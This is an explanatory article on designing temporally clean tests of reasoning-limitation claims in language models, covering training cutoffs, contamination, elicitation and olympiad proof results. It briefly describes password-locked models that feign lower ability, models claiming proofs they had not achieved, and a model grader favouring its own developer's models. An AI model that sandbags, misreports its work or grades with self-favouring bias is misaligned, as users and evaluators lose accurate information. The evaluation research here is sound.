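# Designing temporally clean tests of claimed reasoning limitations in language models

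## What it takes to show that a model cannot do something

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since these programs became good enough to hold a conversation, people have claimed that they cannot do certain kinds of reasoning, such as counting, planning or proving theorems. A *limitation claim* states that a named model, a class of models, or any model of a given design cannot do a stated kind of reasoning. A researcher can test such a claim by giving the model problems and counting the failures, but two faults are common. The model may have seen the answers during training, and the researcher may have settled on the problems, the scoring or even the claim itself after looking at results.

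### How test problems get into the training data

Companies train language models in stages, and test problems can enter at any of them. NVIDIA (2026) describes the stages for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. In pre-training, the model processes about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token a little better. The model then trains on examples of code, mathematics and tool use, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the algorithm makes the kinds of responses that scored well more likely. Finally, in distillation, stronger "teacher" models guide further training on the model's own attempts.

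The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, no new text entered the training data. It can differ between stages of training. NVIDIA gives September 2025 for pre-training and May 2026 for the later stages, so a tester who used only the earlier date would treat eight months of problems as new when the model may have trained on them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025 in the comparison table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but the training data ran to July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and a tester needs the later date.

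Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise treating them as a guideline. They told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November 2023, and it then correctly dated a mid-November meeting between Biden and Xi. They concede that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit. Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable than using the published date. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a self-declared cutoff of September 2021, a developer's date of July 2024, and a sharp drop in reliable knowledge after September 2023.

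*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. It rarely takes a deliberate act. People copy a new benchmark into code repositories and discussion forums, other researchers build datasets from it, and web crawlers collect all of these. Even access-restricted tests can get in through distillation from another model, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Deleting the exact questions does not undo contamination, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test problem but so similar that learning to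 solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a competitive programming test and for every problem in a test of basic Python. Training on such duplicates can raise scores, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

*Leakage* is the broader term, covering any route by which the answer reaches the model. The answer can come through web search or through the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's chat service mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's own cutoff was November 2024.

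### Three strengths of claim

"Models cannot do X" may mean that one model failed in one set-up, that all current models fail, or that any model of this design must fail. People switch between these claims without noticing, though each needs quite different evidence.

A fair sample of problems and a full description of the set-up are enough to support a claim about one model in one set-up. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum to report: the model, the date of the run, the means of access, all the settings, and the complete prompts.

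To claim that no current model can do something, researchers need to test the strongest models available on a stated date and name them. They also need to make a serious effort to get the best performance from each model, called *elicitation*, by using prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. The claim expires when a new model is released, and anyone who repeats it after that has to test again.

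Showing that no model of a given design can do something requires an argument from the design itself, because no number of failures can establish it. The argument must also yield an observable prediction that a single genuine success would refute. Many arguments from design yield no such prediction. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. This is hard to dispute if meaning is a relation between words and a world outside language, but it yields no prediction about how such a system performs on tasks done entirely in text. Later papers still cited it as a finding about performance. One used it to motivate a change to the training procedure, which could not help if the argument is right.

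That last example comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), the first clear statement of the whole problem. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for scholarly statements that make the best systems look less capable than they are. His main case was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to a reading comprehension test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. Papers kept citing this result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", although by 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of trained models. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and half covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. A reader of such a literature will compare the successes of this year's models with the failures of models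 three years older, and may well conclude that the successes are hollow.

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one. The last point matters because some test sets consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. He proposed no such rule for successes because, as he explained in a footnote, developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and eliminate failures. Old reports of success are therefore probably still accurate, while old reports of failure probably are not.

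Bowman grants that overclaiming is harmful too. He worried about underclaiming partly because it can damage researchers' credibility. If researchers call a system incapable when the company that owns it can see it working, the company has little reason to listen when they later call it biased, even if they are right.

### Leakage hides limits, weak elicitation invents them

Leakage produces false successes, but it does much less to undermine a reported failure. If a model had every chance to memorise the answers and still got them wrong, the failure is, if anything, stronger evidence of a limitation. False reports of limitations come from weak elicitation and from *selective reporting*, which means publishing only the runs, models, problems or outcomes that suit the conclusion. Claims of ability and claims of inability therefore require mostly different precautions, and a test meant to settle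 a dispute needs both sets.

Psychologists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with only pre-training, which may be unable to answer a belief question in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

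Some of these auxiliary failures are mundane. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested three Qwen models on mathematics problems, and only 398 of their 450 outputs contained an answer to grade. Marking the other 52 wrong would have produced a failure rate of almost 12% even if every graded answer had been correct.

The most complete practical guidance comes from the example guidelines for elicitation published in 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious bottlenecks have little to do with ability. For example, the software may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Real bottlenecks, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs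 fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on others. Very careful checking, for instance, can use up the budget before the task is done.

The procedure uses two sets of tasks. On the development set, the testers try to fix every type of failure by changing prompts, tools or training. On the test set, they fix only the spurious failures (or count those runs as successes) and leave the real ones unfixed, so that they don't tune the system to the test tasks. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less able than it is unless it receives a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability. This is a kind of *positive control*, a task the model should pass if the test is working,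 included to show that a failure does not come from the set-up.

METR wrote for people who fear underestimating a dangerous system, but researchers who claim that a model has a limitation need the same discipline. METR's division of failures into spurious and real is tentative. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. Whether a failure is spurious or real also depends on the exact claim being tested. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models wrote proofs containing elementary logical errors, but flagged 100% of those errors when asked about the individual steps. This result refutes the claim that the models cannot recognise a valid inference, but it is compatible with the claim that they could not reliably write such proofs.

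Argyle and colleagues also warn against the reverse mistake of blaming every failure on a bad prompt. A researcher who does this can spend months looking for an improvement that never comes, so it is better to decide in advance when elicitation will stop.

### The letters in "strawberry"

For some years the best-known limitation of language models was that they could not count the letter r in "strawberry", usually answering two instead of three. Most observers attribute the error to tokenization. GPT-4, for example, receives the word as the pieces "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception, which implies little about thinking. Argyle and colleagues listed the task among those that may be beyond any language model, in the same paper that warns against reading too much into one failure.

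On 28 April 2026, the ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could now correctly count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s…’* (2026) reports that users then tried "cranberry" and the chatbot failed. In the magazine's own test, it counted two r's instead of three. Success on "strawberry" does not refute the general claim that the chatbot cannot count letters, because the web is full of discussions of the right answer to such a famous failure and developers have an obvious motive to train on it. "Cranberry" is a poor sample too, because people found it by looking for a word that would fail.

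The solution is to draw words at random from a list. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) did this in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, where they asked small models they had trained themselves 2,450 counting questions. An ordinary model got 12.6% right, and one whose tokens carried spelling information got 27.4%. Both models failed all of a further 100 questions that asked for a word spelled backwards.

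### What a run of zeros allows

Zero out of 100 does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose a model solves problems of some kind with probability *p*, and a tester draws *n* of them independently. The chance that it fails all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* still compatible with that outcome, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

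With 10 problems the bound is about 26%, so a model that solves a quarter of such problems could quite easily fail ten in a row. With 60 problems it is about 5%, and with the 100 reversed words about 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 problems. (For large *n*, 3/*n* is close enough.)

The formula assumes that the problems are independent and of the kind that the claim is about. Ten rewordings of one puzzle are closer to one problem than to ten, and problems chosen because a model failed them are not evidence. The formula also assumes that the set-up isn't causing the failures. Rabe and colleagues noticed that their models kept returning the word in its normal spelling, and METR lists failures that all err in the same direction as one sign of a spurious bottleneck. Models this small probably do lack the ability, but more failures in the same set-up would not show that, however many there were.

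A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Whether that counts as being able to do the task depends on whether anything can pick out the successful attempt. A program can check a formal proof, but nobody can check a forecast until the event. If a model fails sixty problems with one attempt at each, its success rate could still be almost 5% per attempt. If that rate held on every problem, 100 attempts at a problem would nearly always produce a success. But the model might instead always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would not help. Only repeated attempts at the same problems can distinguish these cases, so a limitation claim has to state how many attempts it allows. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, made much the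 same demand in 2025 when it asked for work on "reliable upper bounds" on performance within available budgets.

### Five dates

A test is *temporally clean* if the answers were not available to the model and the researcher fixed the claim, scoring and analysis before seeing any result. A test can easily meet one condition and fail the other, as when the problems are new but the researcher chose the pass mark after the run. Whether a test meets both conditions depends on five dates.

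| Event | Where it belongs | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Someone states the claim | Before any result | The claim shrinks or grows to fit the failures |
| The tester fixes the rules | After the claim, before any result | Scoring, exclusions and number of attempts drift towards the wanted answer |
| The developer freezes the model | Before the problems or answers become available to it | Later training takes them in |
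| An author writes the problems | After the freeze, or earlier if they stay secret | Contamination |
| The tester runs the model | Last, on a recorded date | Search tools find published answers, or a hosted model has changed |

A public, dated record of the plan, or *preregistration*, lets outsiders check the first two dates. Dating the problems takes more work than one might expect. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which removed 95 candidates that had come out earlier as preprints. It accepts papers first made public after June 2026, the cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5 and the latest among the models tested. But Anthropic (2026) lists that model as a September release, so a paper from July passes the published cutoff but fails the stricter standard of Paleka and colleagues, who treat only the release date as a safe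 bound.

The stricter standard leaves few tasks to test on. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by models, notes that the leading models' cutoffs are now in mid-2026, so even the period after the stated cutoff holds only a few months of tasks. It also found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, although BioStudyBench, from the same month, lists published cutoffs for models from the first three.

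## Coding and arithmetic problems from before and after the training cutoff

If a model has memorised answers, it should do better on problems published before its training cutoff than on similar problems published later. Programming contests suit this comparison because new problems appear regularly and a computer can check the solutions. In March 2023, Horace He tried the newly released GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. He posted on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If both sets were equally hard for GPT-4, ten successes would all fall in the same set only about once in 90,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The ten failures are weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could not do, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Chris Cundy then reported in a blog post that GPT-4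 had memorised numerical answers from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, built on these two informal tests. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021, the cutoff of the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo versions they tested, and 1,378 from after it. The models wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers counted how many of the site's test cases it passed. They also took 765 older problems and 72 newer ones from Project Euler, and asked the models only for the final number.

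Besides comparing average scores on old and new problems, they counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public code on GitHub, where people post their solutions. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on problems with many posted solutions, but only if those solutions existed when it was trained. They therefore fitted a regression of the pass rate on difficulty and GitHub count, with separate coefficients for problems from before and after the cutoff.

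For Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with a 4.5% rise in GPT-4's odds of passing a test case (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). For problems from after the cutoff, the estimated rise was 0.0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to +1.4%, which excludes an effect as large as the earlier one. For Project Euler problems from before the cutoff, the corresponding rise was 47.8%. Neither model solved any of the Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

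This is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't measure how much contamination added to the score. A 4.5% rise in the odds would raise a pass rate of 20% to only 20.7%. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were less clear. Its estimates for Codeforces were 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after, with overlapping intervals. The 2024 conference version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, required a significant difference between the two periods to conclude that there was contamination, and its summary mentions only GPT-4. A separate probe found no sign of memorisation, because the models were no better at recalling the titles of problems with many copies.

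The result also doesn't show that GPT-4 could only recite. It still did better on easy Codeforces problems than hard ones when the problems were newer, which Roberts and colleagues took as a sign that memorisation wasn't the whole explanation. Its score of zero out of 72 on Project Euler puts an upper bound of about 4% on its success rate, but only for solving the puzzles without a program, a handicap few people would accept either.

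The main confound is that newer problems may be harder. Roberts and colleagues found signs of this in Codeforces problems, where the median test input rose from 18 characters for older problems to 38 for newer ones in the public test cases, and from 21 to 27 in the private ones. Comparing popular with obscure problems within each period removes part of this confound, because a general rise in difficulty affects both. It doesn't help if popular problems also changed in some other way.

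### A second arithmetic test that nobody had published

Another approach is to write new problems that match the old ones. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that developers used for years as a standard test of reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a matching set, GSM1k, for the data company Scale AI without help from any language model. They kept it as a *held-out set*, a set of test problems kept secret from model developers.

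The writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and wrote problems with the same number of steps as the examples. They produced 2,108. A second group solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded the problems where the answers disagreed. After a further quality check, they dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They then tested how well the two sets matched. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, although a group this small could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers also ran two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed. This was a good idea, but one of them, GPT-2, solved less than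 1% of either set, which is too few to show which set is harder.

The largest drop was 8 points. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the drop under a second prompt. A minus sign means that the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
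| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The leading models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

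A drop in score can also have causes other than contamination. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A developer can cause a drop by training on similar problems, or by picking the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K, even if the model never saw a test question.

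DeepSeek-Math's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, it solved 18.7% of GSM8K and appeared to do better on the new problems. With the second prompt, it solved 76.0% of GSM8K and had one of the largest drops of any model on the new problems. Results from the standard prompt alone would have supported the false claims that the model could not do school arithmetic and that it showed no sign of overfitting.

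### LiveCodeBench, month by month

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) again used dated contest problems and plotted scores by month. The benchmark initially had 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024, mostly from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score was the share of programs that passed every test.

DeepSeek's largest base model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems published from November 2023 onward, which Jain and colleagues give as its official cutoff date. Mistral's code model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. There are about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so each month's score is noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 60% to about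 0%.

Harder problems probably don't explain the drops either. GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, before the first problem in the set, and its scores showed no drastic change over the same months. If LeetCode had suddenly become much harder in September, GPT-4 Turbo's scores should have dropped too. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores also hardly dropped on AtCoder. Perhaps fewer people copy AtCoder solutions to places where crawlers find them, although Jain and colleagues did not test this.

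### Subtracting the difference in difficulty

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of an event from a trend that would have happened anyway. In a hypothetical test for contamination, model A scores 80% on problems from before its training cutoff and 60% on problems from after it. Model B's cutoff is later than both sets, so its training data could include either, and it scores 82% on the older problems and 78% on the newer ones. B's 4-point drop is the estimate of how much harder the newer problems are.

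(80 − 60) − (82 − 78) = 16

The method attributes the remaining 16 points to contamination. Without it, A would have scored about 64% on the older problems.

This subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is often false when scores are near 100%. Suppose B had scored 98% and 96%. The subtraction would then attribute 18 points to contamination. But B's failure rate doubled, and its odds of success fell by about half. If A's odds fell in the same proportion, its score would drop from 80% to about 66% from difficulty alone, leaving only 6 points for contamination. The data don't show whether points or odds are the right scale, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the scores and pick a control model with roughly the same ability as A.

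The method also requires that B benefited equally from any exposure to the two sets. Older problems have had more time to spread, so B may have memorised more of them. Part of its 4-point fall would then be due to contamination rather than difficulty, and the 16-point estimate would be too low. The opposite error occurs if B memorised nearly everything in both sets. Its scores would stay level however hard the new problems were, and the method would attribute the effect of a real rise in difficulty to contamination. A control whose cutoff comes before both sets avoids these two errors, and GPT-4 Turbo can serve as one in LiveCodeBench.

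Model A must not have been trained on the newer problems. If it was trained on some of them, its score of 60% is inflated and the estimate is again too low. The cutoff must also not coincide with any other change that affects A and B differently. If the contests began to include more geometry at that point and A was weaker at it than B, the result would look just like contamination.

Finally, the estimate of 16 combines four noisy scores. If the scores are treated as independent, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 33 with 100 problems in each set, and from about 9 to 23 with 500. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because both models attempt the same problems, and a paired analysis can use this.

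*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies a related check to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, testing each model for a break at its own cutoff and at the other models' cutoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a break only at their own cutoff (*p* = 0.023 and 0.017). If the problems had generally become harder, both models should have shown breaks at the same date. The *p*-values are only moderately strong evidence, but the pattern is hard to explain without contamination.

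### Which date to use

All these comparisons depend on the training cutoff, which outsiders can rarely check. None of the ten leading models reviewed in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) had a disclosed training corpus, although some had a stated cutoff.

A single cutoff date also hides differences between sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various open models predicted each version. The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the models were best at predicting versions from mid-2019, because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents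 in that training data dated from before 2023. Another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other sites.

If a model saw few problems from the last months before its stated cutoff, it will perform on them much as it does on new problems. Including them in the "before" set therefore weakens the comparison by making contamination look smaller. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), a test of factual knowledge, found that some models' scores began to fall before their cutoffs, probably because the models had seen less data from those months. Problems from this period are still not safe to use as unseen tests, because the model may have seen some of them.

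Problems that seem new may also have been in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. The same model name can also refer to versions with different cutoffs. The GPT-4 version that Roberts and colleagues tested had a cutoff of September 2021, whereas *Prompting from the bench* (2025) lists 1 December 2023 for "GPT-4". A problem from 2022 was published after the first cutoff but may be in the training data of the later version. A company can also replace the model behind a name without telling users.

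A recently published problem may be a reworded version of an older one, and a model can learn the answer to a problem by training on a reworded copy. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Illusion of Reasoning* by fine-tuning a Qwen mathematics model on six paraphrases of each problem in half of an olympiad-level test. The model's accuracy rose on the original wording of those problems and stayed about the same on the other half. Checking publication dates would not reveal this kind of overlap, so a tester also has to search older material for near-copies.

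### Why written reasoning hides the signal

Lan and colleagues mainly wanted to detect contamination that leaves no drop in the score. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model can work out a problem, it will get it right whether or not it has memorised the answer, so a normal test cannot distinguish the two cases. They therefore stopped the models from reasoning in writing. For open models, they started the response with a phrase that introduces the final answer, so that the model had to give the answer immediately. They told closed models to give only the answer.

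Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model memorised it. Another model therefore rewrote each problem with new names and new numbers of similar size, keeping the steps the same. Human raters judged the two versions equally difficult in 93 of 100 cases for GSM8K and 94 of 100 for MATH, a harder test. A model that does the arithmetic internally should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the answer should do better on the original.

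The first test used problems that the developers had openly included in training. When allowed to write out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of the GSM8K training problems and 96.2% of the altered versions, which showed no sign of contamination. Without written reasoning, it solved 42.3% of paraphrased GSM8K problems that kept the original numbers and 33.2% of the versions with new numbers. On MATH, it solved 49.3% of the originals and 31.3% of the altered versions. GSM1k, which was published after the model's cutoff, served as the control. The corresponding scores were 23.3% and 22.2%, which suggests that the new numbers did not in themselves make the problems much harder.

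Lan and colleagues convert the *p*-value of each gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For *p* below about 0.37, they calculate

*B* = 1 / (−*e* · *p* · ln *p*)

and report *B* / (*B* + 1). Here *B* is the most that the result could favour contamination over no contamination, and the calculation assumes that the two were equally likely at the start. The score is therefore an upper bound on the probability of contamination, which is easy to miss in a number called "confidence". A result with *p* = 0.05 gives 0.71 at most.

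Among commercial models, GPT-4o scored 0.98 on a 500-problem sample of MATH, where it solved 38.0% of the original problems and 32.9% of the altered versions. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.55 on both MATH and GSM8K, which is close to no evidence. Cleaner data might explain the difference, but Lan and colleagues decline to name a cause. The method may become harder to use on closed models if developers train them to reason step by step regardless of instructions.

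Rewording questions can also hide contamination. *Test of Time* reports that after a language model rewrote LiveCodeBench problems, the same models' scores no longer fell after the cutoff. This would be expected if part of the advantage on old problems came from recognising their exact wording. A flat curve on rewritten questions therefore does not show that a model's training data was clean.

### How much contamination matters now

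Recent estimates of how much better models do on material from before their cutoff range from zero to more than 20 points. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding online discussions, found that models on average had no consistent advantage on threads from 2008–2018 over threads from early 2026. But the old threads came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference in difficulty could have cancelled out an effect of contamination. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that forecasting accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher on questions settled before a model's cutoff.

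Much of this range probably comes from whether the model could have found the answer without having seen it. Reasoning alone can't settle most forecasting questions in advance, so knowing the outcome helps a great deal. On school arithmetic, a strong model gains almost nothing from memorisation, as both GSM1k and the full-reasoning scores of Qwen2.5-Math show. Contamination should therefore inflate scores most on problems a model cannot yet solve reliably. Those are also the problems people use to test limitation claims, so a small effect on an easy benchmark doesn't justify skipping the precautions on a hard one.

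## New olympiad papers and the claim that models cannot write proofs

Mathematical olympiads publish hard new problems every year, so they can be used with little risk of contamination to test a skill that models have not yet mastered. By early 2025, the leading models did about as well as top students on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But a model can sometimes find the answer by working out small cases and guessing the pattern. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through contests such as the AIME, requires complete proofs.

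### Six problems and eleven models

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of USAMO 2025 within hours of the problems' release in March. Each model tried every problem four times. The prompt asked for a full proof and warned that human judges would grade it. The four graders had all competed for places on their national olympiad teams. Two of them independently graded each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the graders wrote one from solutions they had checked. They also practised grading on three problems from the year before.

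The first round covered six models. None averaged more than 2 points out of 42, and none of their 144 attempts earned full marks. Petrov and colleagues later added five models and revised the paper. The table also shows the scores that OpenAI's o3-mini gave the same proofs.

| Model | Round | Human graders | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Later | 12.6 | 18.4 |
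| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | First | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | First | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | First | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The four best models were all added to the comparison later, which weakens it in two ways. Their proofs were not fully anonymized, so the graders' expectations may have influenced the scores. And o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out after the contest, when solutions were already online.

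The release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear. Petrov and colleagues describe it as available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) says that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%, which implies that Gemini, with 25%, was not released before it. The tested version has "03-25" in its name, a date a few days after the contest, so *Beyond Benchmarks* is probably right. A model released so soon after the contest is unlikely to have trained on the problems, but the best score that counts as strictly clean depends on the release date.

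Contamination cannot explain the failures. Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the other four, so none of those 176 attempts was a complete proof, even though some models might have seen the solutions.

The graders noted the first serious error in each proof. Most often it was faulty logic, such as an unjustified step. Some models dismissed crucial steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases always held, and most tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Their algebra was generally sound. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not. Petrov and colleagues single out only two exceptions, both attempts in which o3 admitted that it had no rigorous solution.

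Some errors probably came from training that rewarded a correct final answer. QwQ derived that every even number satisfied the conditions of problem 5 but gave only 2 as its answer, apparently because it was trained to end with a single boxed value.

If o3-mini had been the only grader, most of the models would have seemed able to earn nearly half the marks. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times the human graders' score, and gave QwQ, one of the weakest models, its highest score. o4-mini came closer to the human graders, but it overrated models from OpenAI, its own developer, by an average of 8.5 points and the others by 2.8.

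### What the result supported

Petrov and colleagues concluded that "current LLMs are still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning." This claim covers all models, but only as of early 2025. They also suggested that existing reinforcement learning methods might not be enough, and said that closing the gap would take substantial advances. They did not claim that language models cannot write proofs at all, though it is easy to remember the result that way.

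The evidence for the dated claim was strong in some respects. The problems were new to the first six models, and expert graders followed a scheme written before they began. There was also a positive control, though only in hindsight. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on problem 1 in all four attempts, so the prompt and the grading allowed a model to succeed.

Six problems is a small sample, however. A model that fails all six could still solve up to 39% of such problems, by the formula for a run of zeros. A rate that high is unlikely given how little partial credit was awarded, but the test could not distinguish a model that solves one olympiad problem in ten from one that solves none.

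Elicitation was also minimal. Each proof came from a single response to a single prompt, without tools, and nothing checked the proof or picked the best of the four. This supports a claim about the models in that set-up, but not about the best they could do. Dekoninck and colleagues cite a program by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that had a model draft a proof, look for errors and revise it. The program did well on the problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Software that calls a model many times and checks its work is called a *harness*.

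The two versions of DeepSeek-R1 are evidence against a fixed limit, because an update to the same model raised its score from 2.0 to 12.6 in a few months. Contamination may have contributed, but the gain came almost entirely from the two easiest problems. A model that had memorised the online solutions would probably have improved on the others too.

### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

The IMO is harder than the USAMO, and people had been betting for years on when an AI system would win gold there. In July 2024, a Google system reached silver level by solving four of the six problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the system took two to three days. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini had written proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. This was four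 months after the USAMO test, and the version was based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 25% on that test. The result showed that a language model could write olympiad proofs, without further argument about how such models are designed.

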